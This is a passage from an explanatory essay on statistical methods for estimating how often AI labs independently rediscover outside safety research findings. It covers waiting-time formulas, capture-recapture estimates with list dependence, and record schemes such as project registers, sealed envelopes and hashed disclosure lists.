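The 30% needs a justification. Under the formula for a lab's silence, an investigator who thinks the lab publishes only a fifth of such results needs a prior of 35% to reach 30%. If the lab publishes four-fifths of them, the prior has to be 68%, which is a lot to assume about a lab that has shown no sign of having the results.

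The true figure could fall outside either bound. If one of the five pairs counted as independent involved an unrecorded conversation, the lower bound falls to 10%. The upper bound leaves out lab projects that stopped when the outsider published, and each one that would have finished within six months raises it by 2.5 points. There could be many of these, because among structural biologists, teams that learned of a rival midway through a project outnumbered those that had already deposited their structures.

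If the investigator cares only about these 40 findings, there is no sampling error. But anyone using them to predict results for next year's findings has to allow for chance. The 95% confidence interval is about 5% to 26% for 5 out of 40, and about 30% to 59% for 17.6 out of 40. Together they span 5% to 59%, which is a very wide range, but even its upper end is well below 100%.

For a new finding that isn't on the list, the range is only a starting point. Suppose a lab had published a research plan that named the same question, and the investigator thinks such a plan is four times as likely if the lab would have reached the finding in time as if it wouldn't have. Multiplying the odds by four raises the low end of the range from 12.5% to 36% and the high end from 44% to 76%. Evidence about one project can easily matter more than the base rate, as Anthropic's May 2023 notes did for sparse autoencoders.

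### From a rate to a waiting time

A rate for six months doesn't directly answer whether a lab was one year or ten years behind. If the chance of discovery stays constant, though, the investigator can work out the wait. Let p be the chance that the lab reaches the finding within a window of length w, given that it hasn't already. Then

**P(the lab still hasn't reached it after time t) = (1 − p)^(t/w)**

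**median wait = w × ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)**

With a 12.5% chance every six months, the median wait is 0.5 × ln(0.5) / ln(0.875), or about 2.6 years. With a 20% chance, it is about 1.6 years.

Clancy does a similar calculation for research in general. If somebody drops an idea and the chance of anyone else publishing it stays at 2 to 3% a year, there is a 54 to 67% chance that nobody has published it after 20 years. If the 2 to 3% is spread over a two-year project, the figure rises to 74 to 82%. For important ideas he considers a rate of 10% a year, which leaves only a 12% chance that nobody finds the idea in 20 years.

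Clancy also makes a rough estimate from patents. Examiners sometimes reject an application because an earlier patent already covers the invention. From these rejections, he estimates that inventors reinvent at most about 8% of patented inventions over a later decade, or around 0.8% a year. He hesitates to put much weight on this estimate because some of the rejected applicants may have been adapting an invention they knew about, while other people searched the records and gave up before applying.

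| Chance of discovery | Median wait if it stays constant | Median wait if the rate doubles every year | Not found after 20 years, if constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in six months | 1.6 years | 1.2 years | Under 0.1% |
| 12.5% in six months | 2.6 years | 1.7 years | 0.5% |
| 10% a year | 6.6 years | 2.9 years | 12% |
| 3% a year | 23 years | 4.6 years | 54% |
| 2% a year | 34 years | 5.1 years | 67% |

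The invented rates at the top are roughly ten times Clancy's 2 to 3%, so they shouldn't be read as typical. His rates are for an average paper and count a discovery by anyone.

The third column keeps the chance of discovery in the first window the same but assumes that the rate of discovery doubles each year. This hardly changes the wait for findings that the lab would have reached soon anyway, but it cuts a 34-year wait to five years. When the starting rate is low, the assumption about growth therefore matters more than the rate itself.

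### Why the chance may not stay constant

The number of people looking for findings in AI safety has clearly grown. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years, though this overstates the growth in working researchers because MATS turns most applicants away.

Better tools can change the chance much more suddenly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that the model found a flaw that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. An estimate of the yearly chance of finding that flaw, based on its first 26 years, would have been very low and badly wrong for the next year. Anthropic limited access to roughly 50 organizations, so the chance of finding such flaws rose for them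 first. A single estimate of how long it would take "anyone" to find a flaw would hide that difference.

The rate can also fall when researchers lose interest in a subject or labs stop building the kind of model it concerns. And an average rate can hide large differences between findings. Suppose that, of the 40 findings, ten each had a 50% chance of being reached every six months and the other 30 had no chance at all. The average is again 12.5%. The formula predicts that the lab will have reached 20 of the 40 after 2.6 years, but it will have reached only the ten easy ones, or nearly all of them, and will never reach the other 30.

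Investigators should therefore be wary of extending a rate more than a year or two beyond the window it came from, and should estimate it again whenever a much better tool appears.

### Findings the lab already held

The waiting-time formula applies only to findings the lab didn't yet have. For findings it had already reached, the wait is zero, so the investigator shouldn't put the 44% into the formula as if it were a rate of discovery. A better calculation separates the two groups, with s as the share that the lab already held:

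**P(lab has it by t) = s + (1 − s) × [1 − (1 − p)^(t/w)]**

In the example, the lab already had 9.6 of the 40 findings, so s is 24%. It reached eight of the remaining 30.4 in six months, so p is 26%. These values give a 78% chance that the lab has any given finding after two years. Treating the whole 44% as a six-month rate would give 90%.

Even 78% may be too high. The lab had probably also finished some of the eight before the outsider published, and those cases show little about how quickly the lab finds new things.

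The software flaws Anthropic found are a real example of a stock of findings that outsiders can't see. When it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed, so it couldn't responsibly disclose their details. An outsider who reported one of those unfixed flaws the next day would have looked like its only discoverer, even though Anthropic had already found it.

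### Estimating how many findings there were to make

All these rates are based on what outsiders found. Capture-recapture is a method for estimating how many findings were available altogether, including those that nobody made. Ecologists use it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and then check how many animals in a second catch have marks.

Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, derive the formula for counting killings. Let n1 and n2 be the lengths of two lists, m the number of items on both, and N the unknown total. If the lists are independent, the first should contain the same share of the second list as it does of everything:

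**m / n2 = n1 / N, so N = n1 × n2 / m**

Suppose outsiders published their 40 findings and the lab published 20 on the same subjects, with eight in common. Then N, the total number of findings available, is 40 × 20 / 8, or 100. Together they made 52 different findings, which leaves 48 that nobody made. The lab made 20% of the available findings.

Suppose the lab has three of the eight common findings only because its staff talked to the outsiders. Without that contact, the lab's list would have 17 findings and the overlap would be five. The estimate of N becomes 40 × 17 / 5, or 136, so neither group had made 84 of the findings, and the lab had made only 12.5% of the total on its own. Statisticians call it positive dependence when being on one list makes a finding more likely to be on the other. It inflates the overlap, so the estimate of N is too low and rediscovery looks more common than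 it is.

Positive dependence can arise without any contact between the two sides if some findings are easier to notice than others. Suppose there are 50 prominent findings, of which each side makes 40%, and 400 obscure ones, of which each side makes 5%. Each side then has 40 findings, and if they work separately, they will have about nine in common. The formula gives an N of 178, but the true number is 450. The lab has made over 20% of the outsiders' findings but only 9% of all those available.

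Lum and Ball give a real example of how much this can matter. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics used two lists to estimate that police killed 7,427 people in 2003–2009 and 2011, assuming the lists were independent. But many states found cases for one list solely through the media, and killings that attract coverage were probably more likely to appear on the other list. Lum and Ball took typical levels of dependence from killings in Colombia, Kosovo, Guatemala, Sierra Leone and Syria, since they had at least three lists for each country. Correcting for that dependence raised the US estimate to about 10,000.

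An investigator who can't measure the dependence can still set limits on it. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, use an odds ratio, which here is how many times higher the odds are that the lab made a finding if outsiders also made it. With two lists,

**N = findings on either list + odds ratio × (outsiders only × lab only) / both**

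In the example, N = 52 + odds ratio × (32 × 12) / 8. An odds ratio of 1 means independence and gives 100 again. If the investigator thinks the ratio is between 1 and 4, the estimate of N is between 100 and 244.

A third list helps, because comparing three lists can show how strongly pairs of them depend on each other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three lists to count cases of disease, partly because the hospital doctors who supply one database often report cases to the others too. In AI safety, a second lab could provide the third list, but some of the dependence will remain if people at both labs mentor in the same programmes.

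The error can also go the other way. If a lab drops a project because an outsider has published, a finding on the outsiders' list becomes less likely to appear on the lab's. The overlap is then too small, the estimate of N is too large, and rediscovery looks rarer than it would have been. In Lum and Ball's experience dependence is mostly positive, but their lists recorded killings, where nothing equivalent happens, so that experience doesn't show that dependence is mostly positive in research.

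The formula also assumes that N stays fixed while people compile the lists. But each new model makes new findings possible, and a looser definition of a match merges several findings into one. N is therefore only a rough guide to how much of a subject people have covered. It can still help reveal dependence between the lists. If experts were confident that about 400 findings were available, we would expect lists of 40 and 20 to share only two by chance, so an overlap of eight would suggest contact or a shared interest in prominent questions.

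### Records that would narrow the range

The 12.5% to 44% range is wide mostly because records are missing, rather than because there are few findings. Four kinds of record would help narrow it.

A register of project start dates would help with the three pairs that failed the independence check, and would reveal projects that labs dropped midway. Each team would enter its question and start date, and the register would publish the entry after a fixed period. The register has to include projects that fail. If a lab tried to answer the outsider's question and failed, that is good evidence that it needed help, but people tend not to publish such results. *Publication bias in the social sciences* (2014) followed 221 studies from an American programme that runs survey experiments for researchers, so its authors knew about every study from the start. It found that strong results were 40 percentage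 points more likely to be published than null results.

Sealed results would show what a lab had found without requiring the lab to publish. The French Academy of Sciences has accepted sealed envelopes since 1735 and had received more than 18,000 by 2012, according to Pour la Science (2013). The academy's *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004) states that their purpose is to establish a definite date for a discovery without publication. Authors can ask the academy to open an envelope after two years, and the academy may open it after 100.

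One envelope held work by the mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin on an equation that describes how particles diffuse. He sealed it in February 1940, while serving in the French army, and died a few months later. The academy opened it in 2000, and mathematicians recognized him as a forerunner. For those 60 years, anyone who relied only on published work to judge whether others would have reached the same results would have missed him.

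But a sealed, dated note doesn't establish that its author worked independently. On 20 July 1869 Louis Pasteur read a new Austrian publication about a silkworm disease he had been studying. Six days later, to avoid any argument about priority, he deposited a sealed note disputing its conclusions point by point. The note proves what he thought that day, but he had already read the rival work.

Authors also choose which envelopes to open. Pour la Science reports that they have asked the academy to open only a small fraction, apparently because most had no rival claim to answer. In 1903 and 1904, the physicist René Blondlot deposited several envelopes about "N-rays", which turned out not to exist, and he never asked the academy to open them. A scheme for labs would need a compulsory opening date, like the Protein Data Bank's one-year limit, so that labs couldn't reveal only the envelopes that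 make them look good.

Anthropic already does something similar for software flaws. By 2 November, its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) had listed 7,349 hashes, each computed from the details of one flaw it plans to reveal later. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash and date remain on the list, so mistakes are harder to remove quietly. But the dates come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or posted the hash, so an outsider who wants a firm date has to save copies of the page. The list also covers only flaws Anthropic has reported or plans to report, while its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws in a year. A similar list for safety research would need an independent time stamp and a rule about which results go on it.

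Labs could also disclose their earlier work on request. In the example, the lab would search its files for all 32 unmatched findings and let an auditor check the answers. If the auditor confirmed that the lab had already reached three of them, the upper bound would fall from 44% to 27.5% (11 out of 40). The lab wouldn't have to reveal any technical details, only how many of the findings it had and when it reached them. Disclosure would also help outsiders. *On closed-door AI safety research* points out that they currently have to guess what labs are doing, and some of them waste effort repeating it.

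Forecasts would help most with new findings. On the day an outside paper appears, an investigator could ask forecasters whether a named lab will publish a matching finding within six months, and score their answers later. Scoring is essential because experts can misjudge these odds. The structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed misjudged the chance of being beaten, and they also thought a beaten team had only a 67% chance of publishing its own paper, when the actual figure was 85%.

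A forecast of publication still isn't an estimate of P(X, t), because the lab might publish a matching result only after learning from the outside work. If labs registered their projects, the investigator could also ask whether the lab had already started on the question when the outside paper appeared, and the register would eventually provide the answer.
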